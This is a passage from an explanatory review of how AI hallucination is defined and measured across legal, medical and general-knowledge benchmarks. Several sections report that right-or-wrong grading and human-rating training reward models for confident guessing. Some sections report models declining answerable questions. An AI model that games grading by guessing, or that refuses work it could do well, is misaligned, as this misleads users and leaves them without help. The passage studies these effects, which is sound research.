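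"Large Legal Fictions" measured only conflicts with the facts of the world, because lawyers cannot use a tool that misstates binding law. It found that models hallucinated on 58% to 88% of direct questions about randomly chosen federal cases.

Reducing one kind of hallucination can increase another. If a user's question misstates the law, a model that accepts the mistake is faithful to the prompt but wrong about the law. Dahl and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy may matter more for people who represent themselves in court, while experienced lawyers may be less vulnerable to a model that follows the prompt.

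Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, studied legal research tools that search a database and cite what they find. An answer from such a tool can be right about the law but cite a case that does not support it. The researchers therefore score correctness and groundedness separately, and call an answer hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. The table shows how they would label different answers about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

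| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not scored | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not scored | Incomplete |

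An answer without a citation is incomplete because it lacks the authority a lawyer needs, but it is not a hallucination because it makes no false claim. A partial answer still counts as correct if everything in it is accurate. This legal definition therefore counts fewer omissions as hallucinations than the broad medical definitions do.

Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" in a stricter sense than computer scientists usually do. In computer science, an answer is grounded if it follows the documents the system retrieved, even if they are the wrong ones. Magesh and colleagues also require the documents to contain the law that governs the question, so an accurate summary of a case from the wrong jurisdiction is misgrounded.

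By this definition, the commercial tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, although their makers had advertised them as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. The companies often meant something narrower. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues say this promise can be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents, a standard a tool could meet by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question. One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. Another defined it as a plausible response that is completely false.

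Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, look at citations in documents filed with courts. They list five faults and illustrate each with a court case or an altered legal brief:

- **Non-existent citation.** A man representing himself cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist.
- **Mismatched case name.** A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a reference number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
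- **Wrong page.** A brief cites page 511 of a volume for material on page 514.
- **Misquotation.** A brief quotes a court as saying that a dispute "resides within those exclusions", when the court wrote that it "falls within those carve-outs".
- **Misrepresented content.** A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving defamation that does not appear in the decision.

The misquotation keeps the meaning of the original, so it is much less serious than a made-up rule, which could mislead a judge. Using an automated checker they built, Liu and colleagues found citation errors in briefs that predate language models, so a wrong page number is weak evidence that a lawyer used AI.

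Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT models hallucinate citations, counting only non-existent cases and mismatched names. Their rates, which range from about 1% to 25%, are lower limits because they exclude other errors, such as misquoting a real case.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for a new standard, propose testing for "legal warrant". A legal claim is warranted if the authority for it meets five conditions:

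1. It exists.
2. It supports the claim.
3. It applies in the relevant court and to the facts of the case.
4. It is current on the relevant date.
5. It has the legal status that the answer gives it. An answer fails if it presents a dissenting judge's opinion as binding law, for example.

The test covers only claims that could change what the user does, such as those about a deadline or a right. In the paper's example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The model's answer is yes, with a citation to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists and sets a 30-day limit, which would apply if the opponent were a private company, but rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A program that checked only whether the citation was real and relevant would pass the wrong answer.

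Taranukhin and Shwartz also judge whether the model should have answered, asked for more facts, given a warning or declined. A model that refuses to discuss appeals fails this part of the test if it could have given useful, well-supported information. This standard is broader than hallucination in the usual sense, because a refusal makes no false legal claim.

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that annotators can still label answers when lawyers disagree about the law, by marking the question as unsettled and penalising a model for presenting one side as established. They estimate that experts would need 125 to 250 hours to prepare a test of 250 prompts, but argue that methods requiring less work hide serious risks.

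The evidence for the new standard is still limited. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried it on 18 short answers they wrote, some designed to cite real, relevant sources that did not support the advice. The trial shows that the labels can catch errors that citation checks miss, but it did not measure how often models make those errors. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their case would be weaker if the new scores rarely changed the results of existing tests.

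The standard also adds less to the method of Magesh and colleagues than to a simple citation check, because they would already mark the 30-day answer as incorrect and they already reject cases from the wrong jurisdiction. The main benefit would be recording date, court and legal status separately, which would show why a claim failed.

### Two answers under these definitions

Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that she takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks what she can take for knee pain. The chatbot replies, "Ibuprofen relieves knee pain. Take 400 mg three times a day with food." The first sentence is true, and the dose is normal for an adult. But ibuprofen increases the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin.

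| Definition | Hallucination? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Jeong and colleagues | Yes | The advice is misleading for this patient. |
| Pan and colleagues | Yes | The answer ignores the warfarin and recommends something unsafe. |
| Fu and colleagues | Arguably | The reasoning is poor, but the answer contains no false or invented fact. |
| *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* | No | The answer contains no false or invented fact. |

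If the chatbot had added that ibuprofen does not interact with warfarin, the answer would be a hallucination under all four definitions.

In the legal example, someone asks in 2026 how US courts treat a federal agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. A model replies that courts must defer to any reasonable interpretation, and cites *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. That case did establish the rule, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. The table also shows a second answer, which correctly says that courts must now reach their own interpretation but cites *Miranda v. Arizona* as the authority.

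| Definition | Old rule, citing *Chevron* | Current rule, citing *Miranda* |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | Yes: misstates the law | Unclear: the rule is right, but the citation implies something false about *Miranda* |
| Magesh and colleagues | Yes: incorrect | Yes: misgrounded |
| Liu and colleagues, five faults | No: the case exists and did set out the rule | Yes: misrepresented content |
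| Liu and colleagues, measured rate | No: the case and its name are real | No: the case and its name are real |
| Taranukhin and Shwartz | Yes: the authority is out of date | Yes: the authority does not support the claim |
| Invented authorities only | No | No |

Even a checker who read the cited case would probably accept the *Chevron* answer, unless they also looked for later decisions. In 2023 the same answer would have been correct under every definition in the table.

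## Tests of general factual questions

In tests of general knowledge, each question has one fact as its answer, such as a date or a name, and the response is checked against an answer key. This leaves much less room for disagreement than in medicine or law, where whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on who is judging it. Error rates on these tests are often high, partly because their designers look for questions that models get wrong.

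### How short-answer tests choose their questions

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues asked people to write questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). For each question, the writers read four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one response was wrong. A second person then answered each question independently, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed.

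This screening removes many of the easy questions, so the error rate on SimpleQA is higher than it would be on everyday questions. Anthropic's Claude models, which were not used in the screening, also did poorly, and the best of the four tested got 28.9% right, so the test does not seem to be hard only for OpenAI's models.

Google researchers found further problems with the questions when they prepared *SimpleQA Verified*. For example, 119 of them were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates, questions whose sources disagreed, and questions that relied on websites that restrict AI companies. They also graded numbers less strictly. In the original key, the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282. The original grader marked 8,333 as wrong, but the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

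The corrections made the test easier, so the researchers made it harder again. They favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, and finally dropped 73 that leading models could answer. *SimpleQA Verified* reports how the changes affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. The same model's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as the researchers fixed or removed faulty questions, then fell to 55.6 when they dropped the 73 easy ones.

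Screening can also affect how models compare. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about four points lower on the new version than on the old one, while most other models scored about the same. GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model had helped select the hard questions, which may explain part of the drop.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test built from questions that interest many users, with answers that appear in Wikipedia. Its makers kept only the questions that were difficult for models, so the results do not measure how often those users would get a false answer.

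AA-Omniscience focuses on professional knowledge. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system to write 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question is which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answer, and the team checked their difficulty by trying them on models from many companies.

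The instructions also differ. SimpleQA's prompt contains only the question, but AA-Omniscience's includes an instruction to answer only if confident, because declining is better than answering wrongly. Even so, only three of the 36 models tested by November 2025 gave more right answers than wrong ones.

### Whether more accurate models give fewer wrong answers

A model can become more accurate by replacing wrong answers with right ones, or by attempting questions it previously declined. SimpleQA results from 2024 and 2026 help distinguish these two kinds of improvement. The 2024 figures come from Wei and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues tested the later models, running the four larger ones in February 2026. For those four, they published the accuracy and a score equal to the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of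 wrong answers.

| Model | Year of results | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2026 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2026 | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
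| Grok 4 | 2026 | 49% | 47% | 4% |

For the larger OpenAI and Anthropic models, higher accuracy came with fewer wrong answers. GPT-5 also declined more questions than GPT-4o, so its gain in accuracy did not come from attempting more of them. OpenAI's small models changed mostly in how often they declined to answer. Per hundred questions, GPT-5-mini gave about seven more right answers than GPT-4o-mini, and it gave 70 fewer wrong answers because it declined most of the test.

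Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered similar shares of the questions wrongly, but for different reasons. Gemini attempted nearly all the questions, and about 28% of its answers were wrong. Claude declined a third of the questions, and about 45% of the answers it gave were wrong.

A model that declines more questions is not necessarily more accurate on the ones it answers. In the *SimpleQA Verified* results, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and GPT-5 attempted 94.6%, but their accuracy on the questions they attempted was almost the same, at 54.1% and 53.8%. Claude gave wrong answers to about 16% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 44%, almost entirely because Claude attempted fewer.

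On AA-Omniscience, too, models with similar accuracy had different error rates. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Grok 4 on about 39%, which gives Grok 4 a hallucination rate of 64% by this test's formula. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer correctly, 36%, but had the best overall score because it was wrong on only about 31%. General ability predicted these results poorly. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did better than several newer models that beat it on other kinds of task.

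Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures show a trend up to early 2026, not the rates of the newest systems. The results are also closed-book, meaning the models answered without looking anything up. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search got 95.1% of SimpleQA right. Since about 3% of the questions are faulty, that is close to the highest score a model could get.

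### Why fitting the training text produces errors

To explain closed-book errors, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to reproduce the patterns of its training text cannot do much better at producing valid statements than at judging whether a statement is valid.

The proof divides all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. It then sets up an imaginary judging test. Half of the items are valid statements, which appear as often as they do in the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are E possible errors, the rule is to call a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The proof shows that:

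error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to the statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model whose total was too high or too low could fit the text better by adjusting that total.

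The factor of two comes from the design of the judging test. Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but if the model wrongly accepts an error, it must also write it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that share. The model can also wrongly reject a valid statement, which means that it gives the statement very little probability. If δ is small, the missing probability has to go to other statements below the 1/E cut-off. Valid statements there can take up at most V/E of it, so the rest goes to errors.

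For example, a model that has learned what dates look like but has no information about one person's birthday would give each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The judge therefore rejects them all. This is a mistake only for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the judge's error rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, for the dates the model writes. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

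The bound based on facts that appear once in the training text applies the same reasoning to a large collection of such facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved a version that did not allow for questions or abstentions. The newer version includes both:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. If a model trains on a billion examples about birthdays, 20% of them give a birthday that appears only once, and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is about 19%. The result holds with at least 99% probability.

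Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because their number gives an estimate of how many others never appeared, and the model has no way to learn those. The bound does not imply that models forget the facts that appeared once. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model with δ at zero can get its error rate down to roughly s, so the bound is close to the best possible in this simplified setting.

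Some errors are not caused by missing facts. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model processes the word as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

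### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Pretraining explains why a model has gaps in its knowledge, but not why it still guesses after further training. Kalai and colleagues partly blame right-or-wrong grading, because a guess can earn a point and declining to answer cannot.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale to grade answers to real users' requests. Under its instructions, a response that does not help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair response containing factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by guessing than by declining.

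Their proposal is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The penalty depends on how likely an answer should be to be right before the model gives it. For a threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the cost is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

With a 3-point penalty, an answer that has a probability p of being right has an expected score of

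p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

The average score for an answer is zero when p, its chance of being right, is 75%. An answer with a 90% chance of being right is worth 0.6 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 60% chance is worth −0.6 points, so the model should decline and take zero. Under ordinary grading, the same 60% guess would be worth 0.6 points.

With the penalty, models with the same accuracy can get different scores. The two example models from the first section both get 60 of 100 questions right, but one gets 25 wrong and declines 15, while the other gets 5 wrong and declines 35.

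| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Score with 25 wrong | Score with 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 35 | 55 |
| 75% | 3 | −15 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | −165 | 15 |

Wei and colleagues had already suggested a penalty of this kind for SimpleQA. They noted that the F-score has a loophole, because a model scoring below 50% gains by guessing whenever it has at least an even chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be given the rule before it answers.

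They tested the idea with a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, gives the first answer if the two agree, and declines if they don't. When Wei and colleagues asked models the same questions 100 times, answers that came up more often were more likely to be right, which is some evidence that repetition is informative. The next table shows the method's effect on SimpleQA with no penalty stated.

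| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved the score at all four penalty levels. With no penalty, they told the models to always answer and used the comparison to choose the better of the two responses.

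Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. GPT-5-mini did respond when the researchers told it to make its best guess. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower on the ordinary test because it declined questions that it could sometimes answer.

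### Objections to the account

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only in language models that fit their training text closely, disagreeing with researchers who consider it inevitable in all language models. A system made from a database and a calculator could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed set of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would be far less useful than a chatbot. Their preprint also cites theoretical work in which models that go beyond their training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

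Kalai and colleagues argue that better search tools would not eliminate hallucination. Some questions, such as the date of an unlisted birthday, have no findable answer, and search may not help with mistakes such as miscounting letters.

The grading rule also has limits that its authors acknowledge. Few users state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. The three categories (right, wrong and declined) do not account for hedged answers, requests for clarification or the difference between a trivial error, such as inventing the meaning of an acronym, and a dangerous one, such as inventing the capacity of a lift. A long answer would also count as an error whether it contained one false claim or twenty.

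Grading is probably not the only incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to training on human ratings. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well with it. People often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, so this process can encourage confident errors whatever the public benchmarks reward.

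The experiment with repeated answers shows that ranking models by accuracy would discourage one way of reducing errors, but it does not measure how much of today's hallucination comes from such rankings. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is evidence that the pressure to rank well is not decisive, since the model declined to answer most SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor.

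### What happens when the prompt changes

Most benchmarks present each question in one form, and the total score can hide how much individual answers depend on that form. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) calls this dependence prompt multiplicity and measures it in 16 open models on multiple-choice tests, including the medical test Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

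Their main measure is the share of questions for which a model chooses different answers under at least two versions of the prompt. To create these versions, the researchers reordered the answer options for Med-HALT and the worked examples before the question for TruthfulQA. They paraphrased the text only for tests such as Wiki-FACTOR, in which the model has to choose the factually correct continuation of a passage. The ranges below cover the largest model from each of six families.

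| Test | What changed | Average accuracy | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Order of worked examples | 20–39% | 17–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording | 35–50% | 37–47% |
| Med-HALT | Order of options | 28–35% | 31–61% |

On Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy stayed close to 35% under every version, with a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points, yet its answer changed on about 61% of the questions. Accuracy stayed steady because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

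One question describes a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease, for whom amoxicillin is the safe treatment. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, chose tetracycline every time. A standard benchmark would record the same error for both models, but asking again could expose only Llama 3 8B's mistake, because the Instruct version would repeat its wrong answer.

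Ganesh and colleagues therefore separate persistent errors from what they call randomness. They class a question as random if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt have less than an 80% probability of getting the same choice. Questions that the model answered correctly on the standard version can also count as random, because a different version might produce a wrong answer. In this respect they are stricter than Kim and colleagues, whose re-elicitation test separates errors that some rewording corrects from errors that persist. Models that were right on 25% to 30% of questions on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT were consistently right on only about 15% to 20%.

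The errors on TruthfulQA were mostly persistent, while those on Med-HALT were much more often random. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that models repeat misconceptions from their training text on TruthfulQA and may be guessing on Med-HALT. But some of the gap could come from how the prompts were changed, since shuffling the answer options may change a model's answers more than shuffling earlier examples.

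The team tried four automatic detectors, which were better at separating consistent from inconsistent answers than at separating right from wrong ones. A detector of this kind could therefore miss an error that a model repeats every time. Retrieval reduced errors overall but introduced a new source of inconsistency, because a paraphrased question could make the system fetch a different document.

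These results come from questions with fixed options and from older models, the newest of which belong to the Llama 3 family, so they cannot show how often a current chatbot would change an answer that it wrote freely. The team also did not check that every paraphrase kept the original meaning. The results do show that a stable total score is weak evidence of stable answers. For example, Jackson and colleagues found that models' overall scores on AA-Omniscience barely changed over ten runs, but many individual answers could still have changed.

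### Checking long answers claim by claim

A long answer can't be graded against a single reference answer. FActScore, a method published in 2023, and LongFact, a benchmark from 2024, therefore break the answer into atomic claims, each of which states one fact. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains one claim about her birthplace and another about her prizes. A checker can mark each claim true or false separately, and the results give a claim-level rate.

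LongFact's checker is called SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. According to Fan and colleagues, most later studies use it too. It works in three stages:

1. A language model extracts the claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own.
2. For each claim, a model writes a Google search query and receives short extracts from the results. It does this five times, using the earlier results to improve the next query.
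3. The model decides whether the extracts support the claim.

The extracts can be too short to include evidence from a table or footnote, so SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported. An ambiguous extract may also seem to confirm a false claim. SAFE works best on topics with plenty of material online, like those in LongFact, but these topics are also easy for recent models. Fan and colleagues put the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on LongFact as low as about 1% without web search.

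A model can also improve its rate by making fewer, safer claims. Benchmarks of this kind therefore usually report both the share of claims that are correct and recall, which measures how much of the relevant information the answer includes.

### Conversations with citations

HalluHard is a much harder test of long answers. Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming, and deliberately included obscure material. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Most of the legal questions come from the set that Magesh and colleagues used to test legal research tools.

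Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. The checker takes up to five claims from each answer, looks for each cited source and reads relevant parts of its full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist, the model gets the source's details wrong, or the source does not support the claim.

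In one example, a model correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but misdescribes the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

For programming, the checker marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains any invented package, function or installation command. The average in the table below therefore combines rates per claim for the other three subjects with a rate per answer for programming.

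| Model | Medical guidelines | Research | Law | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

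GPT-5's rate of 71.8% on HalluHard is about 70 times the roughly 1% that its family can reach on LongFact. Harder questions explain some of the difference, and the citation requirement explains more. HalluHard counts a true claim as hallucinated if the cited source does not support it, so the 71.8% may include true claims. A model without web search also has to produce its citations from memory.

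Web search roughly halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but the benefit varied by subject. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude slightly worse on programming.

Search was far better at preventing faulty references than at keeping claims within what their sources said. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that went beyond the source fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and those that went beyond the source fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

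The checker is imperfect. Two postgraduate students independently labelled about 120 claims from ten research answers, and they agreed on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time. The checker's verdicts matched their joint verdicts 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The sample was small and covered only one subject, so small differences between models on HalluHard may not mean much.

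In the subjects that required citations, hallucination became more common as the conversation went on. Models receive the whole conversation, including their own mistakes, each time they answer. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions dealt with narrower problems.

Reasoning helped some models but not others. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better on average than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can lead to longer, more detailed answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

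The team also ran an experiment with 350 short questions to see when models abstain. Some asked about works of art and research papers that did not exist, and others about real but little-known ones. Models were more likely to decline when the work was invented, and they gave more false answers about the obscure real works. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has a chance of being right, while an invented one usually leaves none.

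## Medical tests with set answers or planted errors

Medical exams provide thousands of questions with agreed answers, and language models now do well on them. Pan and colleagues put questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, to 16 models and found a median score of 86%. But exam candidates can assume that one of the options is right and that the patient's details are genuine. Researchers have therefore made harder tests by removing the right option, asking models to judge false answers, or planting an invented detail in a patient's notes.

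### Exam questions with altered options

Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023), in *Med-HALT*, used exam questions from India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States, along with some fake ones, in three tests of reasoning:

- **False confidence.** The model sees a question with a randomly chosen option put forward as the answer. It has to judge whether that option is right and explain why the others are wrong.
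- **None of the above.** The words "None of the above" replace the correct option, and the model has to choose them.
- **Fake questions.** The question is nonsense, written by an expert or by GPT-3.5, and the model has to recognise this.

Four more tests use PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The model receives an article's title, abstract, ID number or web link and must supply the matching title or link from memory. This is a narrower task than finding references on a topic. *Gemini Goes to Med School* (2024) explains that the aim is to check that models acknowledge when they cannot answer, not to make them memorise PubMed.

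The table shows the share of correct responses from some of the models that Pal and colleagues tested in 2023. These models are all obsolete now, but the newer open models that Ganesh and colleagues tested also did poorly on Med-HALT.

| Model | False confidence | None of the above | Fake questions | PubMed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2% | 27.6% | 71.6% | 20.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 42.2% | 77.5% | 97.3% | 8.0% |
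| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.3% | 15.0% | 5.5% | 13.1% |
| Falcon 40B | 18.7% | 58.7% | 99.9% | 30.4% |

Some of the high scores may not show much about the models' ability. The fake-question test seems to have included no real questions, so a model that rejected everything would have got full marks. Falcon 40B scored exactly 40.46% on three of the four PubMed tests, and two versions of another model, MPT 7B, each got that score on one test. The models are unlikely to have recalled exactly the same share of articles in different tasks. They may have been giving a default response that happened to match part of the answer key.

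The Chat version of Llama 2, which was further trained to follow instructions, did much worse than the original on all three reasoning tests. Formatting explains some of the gap, because Pal and colleagues counted unreadable output as a failure, and 41% of the Chat model's responses to the false confidence test were unreadable. But the Chat model had no formatting failures on the fake questions, where its score fell furthest. Formatting can also lose newer models marks. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a concise answer, so the team wrote a marking program that accepts the right answer in several forms.

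Med-HALT also has a score that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts a quarter of a point for a wrong one. By the formula that Kalai and colleagues use, guessing is worthwhile under this penalty whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. A random choice among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so even blind guessing is worthwhile.

Pan and colleagues altered exam questions more aggressively. An automated attacker took MedQA questions that a model had answered correctly and changed them over up to five rounds, for example by inverting the question or adding a distracting story. The median model ended up answering 94% of these questions incorrectly, and the most resilient, o4-mini, 69%. The attacker chose each change after reading the previous answers, so these figures measure how often it could find some change that worked. The most effective single technique, inverting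 the question, succeeded 60% of the time on average.

### Telling true answers from false ones

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, tested whether models could recognise false answers that another model had written. They started with 10,000 questions and answers based on PubMed articles and created the false answers as follows:

1. The model Qwen2.5-14B receives a question, its true answer and the relevant source text. It writes a false answer of about the same length.
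2. Three other models each compare the true and false answers without the source text and choose the one that seems more accurate. The false answer normally stays in the set only if it fools at least one of them.
3. A program checks that the two answers differ in meaning.
4. The number of models fooled sets the difficulty: one for easy, two for medium and three for hard.

If an answer fails these checks, the system revises it or writes a new one. After several failures, it keeps the attempt most similar to the true answer and labels it "easy".

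One of the paper's examples of a false answer is that aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels in immune cells. Other answers count as hallucinations even though they contain nothing false. For example, a model gives "incomplete information" if it is asked how penicillin treats strep throat and replies only that penicillin kills bacteria. About 76% of the set falls under another category, misinterpretation of the question, which can also include true but irrelevant statements. Invented evidence makes up only 0.5%.

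The model under test then sees an answer and has to say whether it is hallucinated. Pandit and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated) with recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.74 overall, but only 0.63 on the hard answers. Nine smaller general models averaged 0.53, and four models with extra medical training averaged 0.52. These are poor results, because a program that flags every answer would score 0.67 if half the answers were hallucinated (a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1).

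The test is particularly hard for three of the smaller models, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, because they were used to choose which false answers to keep. A false answer passed the checks only if at least one of them mistook it for a correct one.

Giving the models the source text raised GPT-4o's score to 0.88 and the average for the smaller general models to 0.78. Adding a "not sure" option also raised GPT-4o's F1, from 0.74 to 0.80, but the model then gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers. All of these models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can detect.

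MedHallu measures how well a model detects hallucinations, not how often it produces them. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5-14B to write the benchmark's false answers, so the mix of error types may also differ from the mix in ordinary use.

Judging statements accurately and writing accurate ones are related abilities, but a model can have the first without the second. The proof by Kalai and colleagues implies that a pretrained model that judges statements badly will also write false ones, but not that a model that judges well will write accurately. Pan and colleagues built a fairly accurate hallucination detector that runs on GPT-4o and o3, yet o3 hallucinated on more than half of their deliberately difficult prompts.

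### Accepting an invented detail

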